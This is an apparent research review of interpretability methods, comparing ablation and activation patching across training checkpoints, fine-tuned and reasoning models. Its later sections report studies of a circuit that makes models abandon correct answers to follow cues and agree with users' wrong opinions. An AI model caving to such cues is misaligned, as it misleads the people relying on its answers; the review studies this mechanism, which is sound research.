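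Sahasrabudhe also shuffled the selectors between prompts, which keeps each selector realistic but makes it wrong for its string. This began to raise the loss about halfway through the plateau, well before the loss on unshuffled prompts fell. The model was therefore already using the selector while its loss still looked flat, so the tiny effects before the drop do not show that the heads were inactive.

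### Problems in comparing checkpoints

If researchers choose heads from the final model and trace them backwards, they miss heads that mattered only early in training. In Pythia 1B, they would have missed three of the first five induction heads. Following a fixed set can also make a pattern look more important than it is. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) reports that a set of heads in Pythia-1.4B increasingly resembled their final attention profile over 19 checkpoints. Some increase is expected, because the comparison is with the end of training. Yet when the 32 heads closest to a similar profile were removed from the final checkpoint of a Llama model, accuracy on pattern tasks fell only from 42.5 to 39.5 per cent.

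Choosing heads by the effect of an intervention can select attention sinks. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) replaced a head's attention pattern with its pattern from a later checkpoint, after an ability had appeared, and measured the change in the right answer's probability. Many of the heads with the largest effects at early checkpoints behaved like attention sinks. Testing whether a head attended most to the first token missed heads that were still turning into sinks, so the paper excluded every head whose attention to the first token had risen for all query tokens.

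**Recomputing the mean.** A head's average output changes during training, so mean ablation needs a new average at every checkpoint. In the earlier model that passes on a single number, inserting a mean m′ from another checkpoint gives an expected squared error of

v + (m − m′)²

where m and v are the current mean and variance. Suppose v stays at 1 while the mean moves from 0 to 5. If a researcher uses the final mean throughout, the error falls from 26 to 1, and the head seems to lose importance although the information it carries has not changed. With a new mean each time, the error stays at 1. Resample ablation avoids this mistake as long as the replacement outputs come from the same checkpoint.

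**A changing starting point.** The same ablation can seem to grow or not, depending on whether researchers measure the fall in points or as a share of what the model could do before. Xu zeroed the same four heads at three points in the training of a 51-million-parameter model that had learned to retrieve a code word from earlier in the text:

| Training step | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Fall in points | Share lost |
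|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 98.2% | 39.6% | 58.6 | 60% |
| 4,000 | 84.3% | 15.1% | 69.2 | 82% |
| 10,000 | 99.5% | 17.3% | 82.2 | 83% |

Between steps 4,000 and 10,000, the fall in accuracy grew by 13 points, but the share of accuracy lost hardly changed. The results for Pythia 1B have the same problem. Zeroing the early heads lowered accuracy by 10.2 points at the first checkpoint, so the intact model's accuracy there must have been at least 10.2 per cent, more than twice its final accuracy of about 4 per cent. The fall of 3.8 points at the end is nearly the largest possible, so the smaller fall does not show that the heads became less important.

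In Xu's study, the share of OLMo 1B's heads that were sinks rose from 7 to 70 per cent between two neighbouring checkpoints. The checkpoints are 147 billion tokens apart, about half of Pythia's entire training, so the rise could have been sudden or gradual. OLMoE already had induction heads at its first public checkpoint, after 20 billion tokens, so the circuit Xu calls its first may have replaced an earlier one.

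Each of Xu's three large models was also trained only once. In six runs of the 51-million-parameter model, the selected heads differed from run to run. Xu therefore makes claims about the amount of turnover, but not about what will happen to any particular head.

### Whether the algorithm stays the same

A circuit can change its heads without changing how it solves the task. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) tested this on indirect object identification in Pythia models. They searched for the circuit separately at each checkpoint, which avoids the bias of starting from the heads found in the final model.

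Individual heads changed roles. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion, without a drop in the model's performance on the task.

To see whether the algorithm had changed, Tigges and colleagues first worked out the circuit in the finished model. Its steps resemble those in GPT-2 small. They then used path patching at earlier checkpoints to measure how much of each step ran through the expected kind of head:

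share = (effect of patching the expected heads) / (effect of patching all heads that could feed the same step)

The share was above 70 per cent for the heads that write the answer and generally above 50 per cent for the other steps. It stayed fairly stable once the circuit had formed, even as heads changed roles. This pattern appeared in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, although the tests covered only about a third of the checkpoints in the larger ones.

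The measure is a ratio, so changes in the model's overall performance affect it less. Tigges and colleagues also took the replacement outputs from prompts with the names swapped, so the main objection to zero ablation does not apply. But their selection of heads favours a high share, because at each checkpoint they included only heads that scored above 10 per cent on a test for the expected role and whose ablation lowered the logit difference. With a share of 50 per cent, another mechanism could also produce much of the behaviour.

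Factual recall seems to involve more change. *Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) traced which heads in OLMo-7B contribute to answers such as "Ottawa" for the capital of Canada, at 40 checkpoints and in the final model. Heads that contributed across many kinds of token kept that role fairly consistently. Heads specific to one fact's answer changed most, and at the last checkpoint before the final model, their overlap with the final set was only 0.2.

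That checkpoint came after 838 billion tokens and the final model after 2,731 billion, so more than two thirds of training took place between them. The number of active heads also grew from 113 to 423 over the whole period, so the overlap between the first and final sets would have been only 0.27 even if all 113 had stayed active. Hakimi and colleagues measured what each head adds to the residual stream but did not ablate any heads, so the changes in role do not show which heads the model needed.

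## Fine-tuned and reasoning models where removing and restoring disagree

Pretraining on large amounts of text produces a base model. Developers then post-train it, for example on worked examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning) or by rewarding right answers (reinforcement learning). If the model behaves differently afterwards, post-training may have built a new mechanism or changed how strongly the model uses one from pretraining. Researchers try to tell these apart by removing or restoring parts of the model, but the two tests can give opposite results for the same part, even with a well-chosen replacement value.

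### Necessary and sufficient components

Ablation tests whether a component is necessary for a behaviour, and restoring tests whether it is sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda explain why neither result implies the other. Suppose components A and B both carry the right signal on the clean prompt and lose it on the corrupted one. The behaviour may need both signals (AND) or only one (OR).

| Test | A AND B | A OR B |
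|---|---|---|
| Remove A alone | Behaviour fails | No change |
| Remove A and B | Behaviour fails | Behaviour fails |
| Restore A alone | No change | Behaviour returns |
| Restore A and B | Behaviour returns | Behaviour returns |

Ablating one component at a time finds both parts of an AND but neither part of an OR, and restoring does the reverse. Backup heads in GPT-2 small roughly form an OR with the name mover heads. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) adds a third arrangement, ADDER, in which the contributions add up and either test finds both parts. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) studies post-training and builds one circuit with each test to distinguish the three arrangements.

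"Sufficient" has a narrow meaning here, because a restored component's activation was computed using clean input from every earlier layer. In an invented example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words. Restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", while restoring the head alone does nothing, although both are necessary for the completion.

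Restoring a component can also succeed by removing interference. On the corrupted prompt, the component may push the model towards a different answer. Replacing its output with the clean one removes that push, and the right answer may then return because other components were already supplying it.

### Two copying tasks learned in different proportions

Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, found a layer that seemed sufficient but not necessary for a task. Their model reads four five-symbol strings, each followed by a label, and must then label a fifth string. Within a sequence, the label is always the string's first symbol (copy-first) or always its last (copy-last), so the model must infer the rule from the examples.

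The transformers had two layers with four heads each and were trained on 20,000 such sequences. In balanced training, the two tasks were equally common throughout. In imbalanced training, 90 per cent of the sequences were copy-last at first, and that share gradually fell to half. All 100 imbalanced runs learned to do both tasks on new sequences, but only 22 of 100 balanced runs did. The comparisons below cover only successful runs.

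The researchers first mean-ablated all attention in the second layer. For the restoring test, they made each corrupted prompt by relabelling the four examples according to the other rule, leaving the fifth string unchanged. They then restored the second layer's keys, its values, or the input to its MLP. Recovery is the share of lost accuracy regained by restoring each one.

| | Imbalanced, copy-first | Imbalanced, copy-last | Balanced, copy-first | Balanced, copy-last |
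|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after mean-ablating second-layer attention | 2.06% | 99.1% | 51.9% | 42.9% |
| Recovery from keys | 81.2% | 39.0% | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| Recovery from values | 19.7% | 19.3% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Recovery from keys and values | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Recovery from MLP input | 54.9% | 89.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

After imbalanced training, the model can do copy-last without second-layer attention, yet restoring that attention's keys and values recovers the task completely. Bruijns and colleagues explain that first-layer attention has already written the copy-last answer into the residual stream, where the second layer's MLP reads it. On their account, second-layer attention could also solve the task but isn't needed, so the two mechanisms would form an OR, where either one is enough.

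Alternatively, the model may copy the last symbol by default, with second-layer attention overriding that default when the examples call for copy-first. The strings use 50 symbols drawn at random, so the first and last symbols match 2 per cent of the time. A model that always copies the last symbol would therefore score 100 per cent on copy-last and 2 per cent on copy-first, almost exactly what the ablated model scored.

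If so, restoring the keys and values works by removing the override. On a corrupted copy-last prompt, the first layer would still write the last symbol, since the fifth string has not changed. If that were enough, as in an OR, the model should still answer correctly, but its accuracy was only 2.8 per cent, so something must have overridden the first layer's answer. Restoring the second layer's queries had no effect, which suggests that the relabelled examples influence the answer only through that layer's keys and values.

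Mean-ablating second-layer attention on the corrupted prompts would test this. If the model then outputs the last symbol, an average that contains no information about the current examples "restores" copy-last as well as the clean values do.

The balanced models fit the same idea. Without second-layer attention, their two accuracies add up to about 95 per cent, as expected if they still copy one of the two symbols, but no longer according to the rule that applies. The MLP results don't establish a route that bypasses attention either, because the MLP's input includes the output of second-layer attention. The two kinds of model still differ in their second MLP, which adds strongly to the right answer's logit for copy-last after imbalanced training but adds almost nothing after balanced training.

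In a second experiment, removing and restoring agreed. Four-layer models learned artificial descriptions of people, and the descriptions had to obey rules, such as that anyone named Alice is a builder. Blocking attention from the last token to the word that triggers a rule made violations more likely. The model predicted what a rule requires when an early layer's attention output was copied from a sentence that triggers the rule into one that doesn't. In the first layer, both effects were larger in models that had seen few violations early in training.

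The interventions support the claim that the mixture of tasks in pretraining affects which components a model uses for those tasks. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of two existing models, because the researchers varied the mixture themselves and repeated the training many times. The evidence doesn't show when each route formed, since the researchers patched only finished models.

Bruijns and colleagues then fine-tuned the models to refuse one task. The balanced models at first refused the other task too, while the imbalanced models rarely did. To find what triggers refusal, the researchers copied activations from prompts for the refused task into prompts for the other one. The second layer's keys triggered refusal in balanced models, while its keys, values and MLP all contributed in imbalanced models. These are largely the components the models had used for the tasks before, so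 the researchers conclude that fine-tuning reused existing circuitry.

That conclusion goes slightly beyond what the test shows. Patching any component that encodes which task the model was given will trigger refusal, even if fine-tuning changed only a later step that turns this signal into a refusal. The experiment shows that refusal depends on a signal from pretraining, but it doesn't identify which weights fine-tuning changed.

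### New heads in reasoning models

Park and colleagues make a stronger claim for post-training, that it produces new attention heads for reasoning. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model that already had some mathematical skill, with versions that had received further training:

- Distillation trains a small model on a larger model's reasoning. They used DeepSeek's published distilled model.
- Supervised fine-tuning trained the model on worked solutions to mathematical problems.
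- GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, samples several answers to each problem and rewards those that score above the group's average.

For the last two, they searched for a circuit every 100 training steps with EAP-IG, the gradient method for scoring edges. They kept the 5,000 highest-scoring edges, filtered out weak ones, and called a head emergent if it was in the later circuit but not in the original model's. The original circuit had 56 heads. Distillation added 32, supervised fine-tuning 34, and GRPO 19 or 20, depending on the training data. Most heads that appeared during fine-tuning stayed, but under GRPO heads appeared and disappeared roughly in step with the reward.

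The prompt pairs make these counts hard to interpret. For the original model, the clean prompt contained the start of its typical answer, such as "To determine the molecular", and the corrupted prompt contained the start of a reasoning model's answer, such as "Okay, so I have this problem". For the reasoning models, the two were swapped. A head could look new because the prompts differ, even if its weights have hardly changed. The contrast also selects heads that respond to a style of opening, and these may not be the heads used to solve the problem.

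Park and colleagues zeroed five to ten of the heads at a time and measured accuracy on competition mathematics (AIME and AMC) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). The table shows percentage accuracy for two distilled models.

| Model and heads zeroed | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, none | 30.0 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 66.2 |
| 1.5B, emergent heads | 26.6 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 59.0 |
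| 1.5B, heads only in the original circuit | 30.0 | 23.3 | 12.1 | 53.0 |
| 7B, none | 40.0 | 43.3 | 35.3 | 81.9 |
| 7B, emergent heads | 53.3 | 46.6 | 35.8 | 78.3 |
| 7B, heads only in the original circuit | 53.3 | 43.3 | 37.3 | 83.1 |

In the smaller model, zeroing the emergent heads lowered every score, but AIME has only 30 problems a year, so its drop from 30.0 to 26.6 amounts to one problem. In the larger model, zeroing the emergent heads raised three of the four scores. Zeroing heads from a circuit for trivia questions had a far larger effect in the smaller model, reducing every score to zero. There was no control with randomly chosen heads.

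Park and colleagues chose zero ablation after first trying mean ablation on the 1.5B distilled model. In that trial, they took five emergent heads and five heads from the original circuit and replaced each head's output with its average at the same token position. Ablating either set lowered accuracy on AMC from about 60 to about 50 per cent. They explain that a suitable average is hard to find for open-ended mathematics because texts differ in length, content and stage of reasoning. For example, the 200th token may belong to the question in one text and to a calculation in another.

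They therefore chose zero ablation as an aggressive test that switches off a group of heads completely. They interpret a large drop "only as evidence of necessity under complete removal", not as a faithful estimate of what the heads normally contribute.

A fall of ten points is substantial, and the two sets of heads may matter about equally on AMC, so failing to separate them is not in itself a fault of mean ablation. Zero ablation didn't show a larger effect for the emergent heads there either. In the table, zeroing them lowered the score by 7.2 points, while zeroing the original heads lowered it by 13.2.

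A further test weakens the claim that training created these heads. Zeroing heads that emerged during supervised fine-tuning reduced scores from 13.3 per cent to zero on AIME 2024, from 38.5 per cent to almost zero on AMC, and from 56.0 per cent to almost zero on MATH. But the scores before ablation are those of the original model. Either it already relied on these heads before fine-tuning, or zeroing them disrupts almost anything the model does. In both cases, the drop does not show that fine-tuning made the heads important.

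Strengthening the same heads is a rough test of sufficiency. When Park and colleagues multiplied the heads' outputs by 1.3 in the original model, the MATH score rose from 56.0 to 58.2 per cent, but the AIME 2024 score fell to zero. For heads that emerged under GRPO, either halving the outputs or multiplying them by 1.3 raised the MATH score and lowered the AIME score. If these heads supplied a skill in proportion to their output, the two changes should have had opposite effects.

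Whether removing heads harms a model can also depend on how many attempts it gets at each problem. Qwen3-8B can answer with or without explicit reasoning, and some heads were in its circuit only when it answered without reasoning. Zeroing some of these heads raised its AIME 2024 score without reasoning from 30.0 to 36.6 per cent, but the intact model solved slightly more problems when allowed up to 64 attempts at each.

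The zero ablations therefore support the claim that certain trained models perform worse without these heads. To attribute the heads to post-training, researchers would also have to show that the same ablation does less harm before post-training, using the same prompts and a matched control.

### A mechanism for following cues

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, asked more directly whether post-training creates a mechanism or adjusts an existing one. They studied cues, pieces of text that favour a wrong answer without giving evidence for it. A model "caves" if it answers a multiple-choice question correctly without the cue but chooses the cued option when the cue is added. The four types of cue were a user's suggestion, a false earlier answer attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about the wrong option, and a worked example with a wrong label.

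For each case where the model caved to the cue, they replaced heads' outputs at the last token with the same heads' outputs on the prompt without the cue. This is a restoring experiment, with the cued prompt as the corrupted one. They ranked the heads by their individual effects, patched the strongest together, and counted how often the model returned to the right answer.

| Post-trained model | Heads patched | Caved answers reversed |
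|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 92% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 8 | 85% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 8 | 69% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 8 | 44% |
| Gemma-2-2B (suggested answers only) | 7 | 80% |

Random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8 per cent of the caving in the first three models. In Llama, a fifth of the test cases were also used to select the heads, so its figure may be slightly too high. The heads work across cue types, because when Gupta and colleagues left one type out of the selection, the chosen heads still reversed 60 to 98 per cent of the caving that type caused in Llama and Gemma-2-9B.

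Ablating single heads had much less effect. In four of five models, mean-ablating the best head found lowered caving by at most one percentage point more than ablating a random head. Restoring only the strongest head in OLMo-2-7B reversed 53 per cent of caved answers, but mean-ablating that head lowered the caving rate only from 58 to 48 per cent and also cut accuracy without a cue from 100 to 83 per cent.

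Removing and restoring could disagree because heads are redundant, as in an OR gate, or because restoring changes a head's output more than removing it does. Suppose the cued option leads by 3 logits on the cued prompt, and one head adds 2 to that lead. On the uncued prompt, the same head subtracts 2. Restoring its uncued output changes the lead from 3 to −1, so the answer switches. Replacing its output with an average of zero only reduces the lead to 1, so the model still picks the cued option.

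### The same heads before post-training

All these figures come from post-trained models. Gupta and colleagues did not patch single heads in the base models, so they have no equivalent ranking of heads for those models. Their evidence that the circuit existed before post-training comes from other tests.

In plain text, base models often give up a correct answer to follow a cue. This is hard to see in chat format, where most of them rarely answer correctly and a cue has few right answers to overturn. When tested in plain text on the same questions, four of six models gave up correct answers significantly less often after post-training.

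They also copied the base model's query and output weights for the relevant heads into a post-trained model. In Tulu-3-8B, caving hardly changed, going from 80 per cent to 81 or 82. The difference between base and post-trained models therefore doesn't lie in those weights, but the copied heads still receive input from the post-trained layers around them. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) addresses this problem by running the same post-trained late layers on earlier states from both the base model and the post-trained model. If a late change works only on the post-trained states, it also depends on earlier changes.

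Another test replaced the attention output of one whole layer at a time with its value on the uncued prompt. Replacing the output of the most effective layer removed on average 51 per cent of caving in base models and 54 per cent in post-trained ones. The same layer was most effective before and after post-training in three of five models. With so few models this is weak evidence, and a layer contains many heads besides those in the circuit.

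The best evidence comes from patching a group of heads in the Llama base model. Gupta and colleagues put eight ordinary dialogue turns or three multiple-choice examples before each question, which made the base model cave in chat format without any training. Restoring six heads identified in the post-trained model reversed 53 and 60 per cent of the resulting cases, while restoring random sets reversed at most 7 per cent. Three of the six heads accounted for almost all of the effect, since restoring the other three alone reversed only 2 to 3 per cent.

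Fine-tuning the same base model on about 200 general assistant examples without cues also raised its caving in chat format, to at least the level of the fully fine-tuned model, which had trained on 939,000 examples. Patching the eight heads from the post-trained Llama reversed 54 to 73 per cent of the caving cases.

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, patched single heads on prompts in which a user states a wrong opinion. In Llama-3.1-8B, a few early heads carry the opinion. Ablating them greatly reduced agreement with it and lowered accuracy only slightly, so removing and restoring both identify these heads. Gupta and colleagues note that the base model has the same heads and that post-training strengthens them. This partly makes up for the missing single-head tests.

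Gupta and colleagues claim only that post-training does not build the circuit they identified. Post-training may still change the circuit's heads or other parts of the model, and the circuit plays only a modest role when models answer in free text.

### Exchanging activations between checkpoints

Exchanging activations between the checkpoints before and after a training stage tests that stage more directly. The final reinforcement learning stage of Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B strengthened the effect of cues, so Gupta and colleagues ran the checkpoints from before and after it with each other's attention patterns in six middle layers. For suggested answers, the exchange moved the cue's effect 61 to 73 per cent of the way to the other checkpoint's level, in both directions.

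The first controls in Tulu failed a criterion set in advance, because random sets of layers that included layer 17, which contains an important head from the circuit, moved the effect about as far as the layers being tested. New random sets that avoided all the circuit's layers moved less than 30 per cent of the difference. The exchange supports the claim that reinforcement learning strengthened cue-following largely by changing attention in the middle of these two models.

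*Represented but misread* (2026) used a similar exchange to locate a change made by supervised fine-tuning. The base version of Apertus, a language model, had a sensitivity score of 0.43 on a text-judging task, while the fine-tuned version was near chance at −0.04. Exchanging the two versions' internal states at the text's tokens made almost no difference. Exchanging them at the question that followed raised the fine-tuned model's score to 0.41 and lowered the base model's to −0.42. Fine-tuning had left the information about the text usable but changed how the model processed the question about it.
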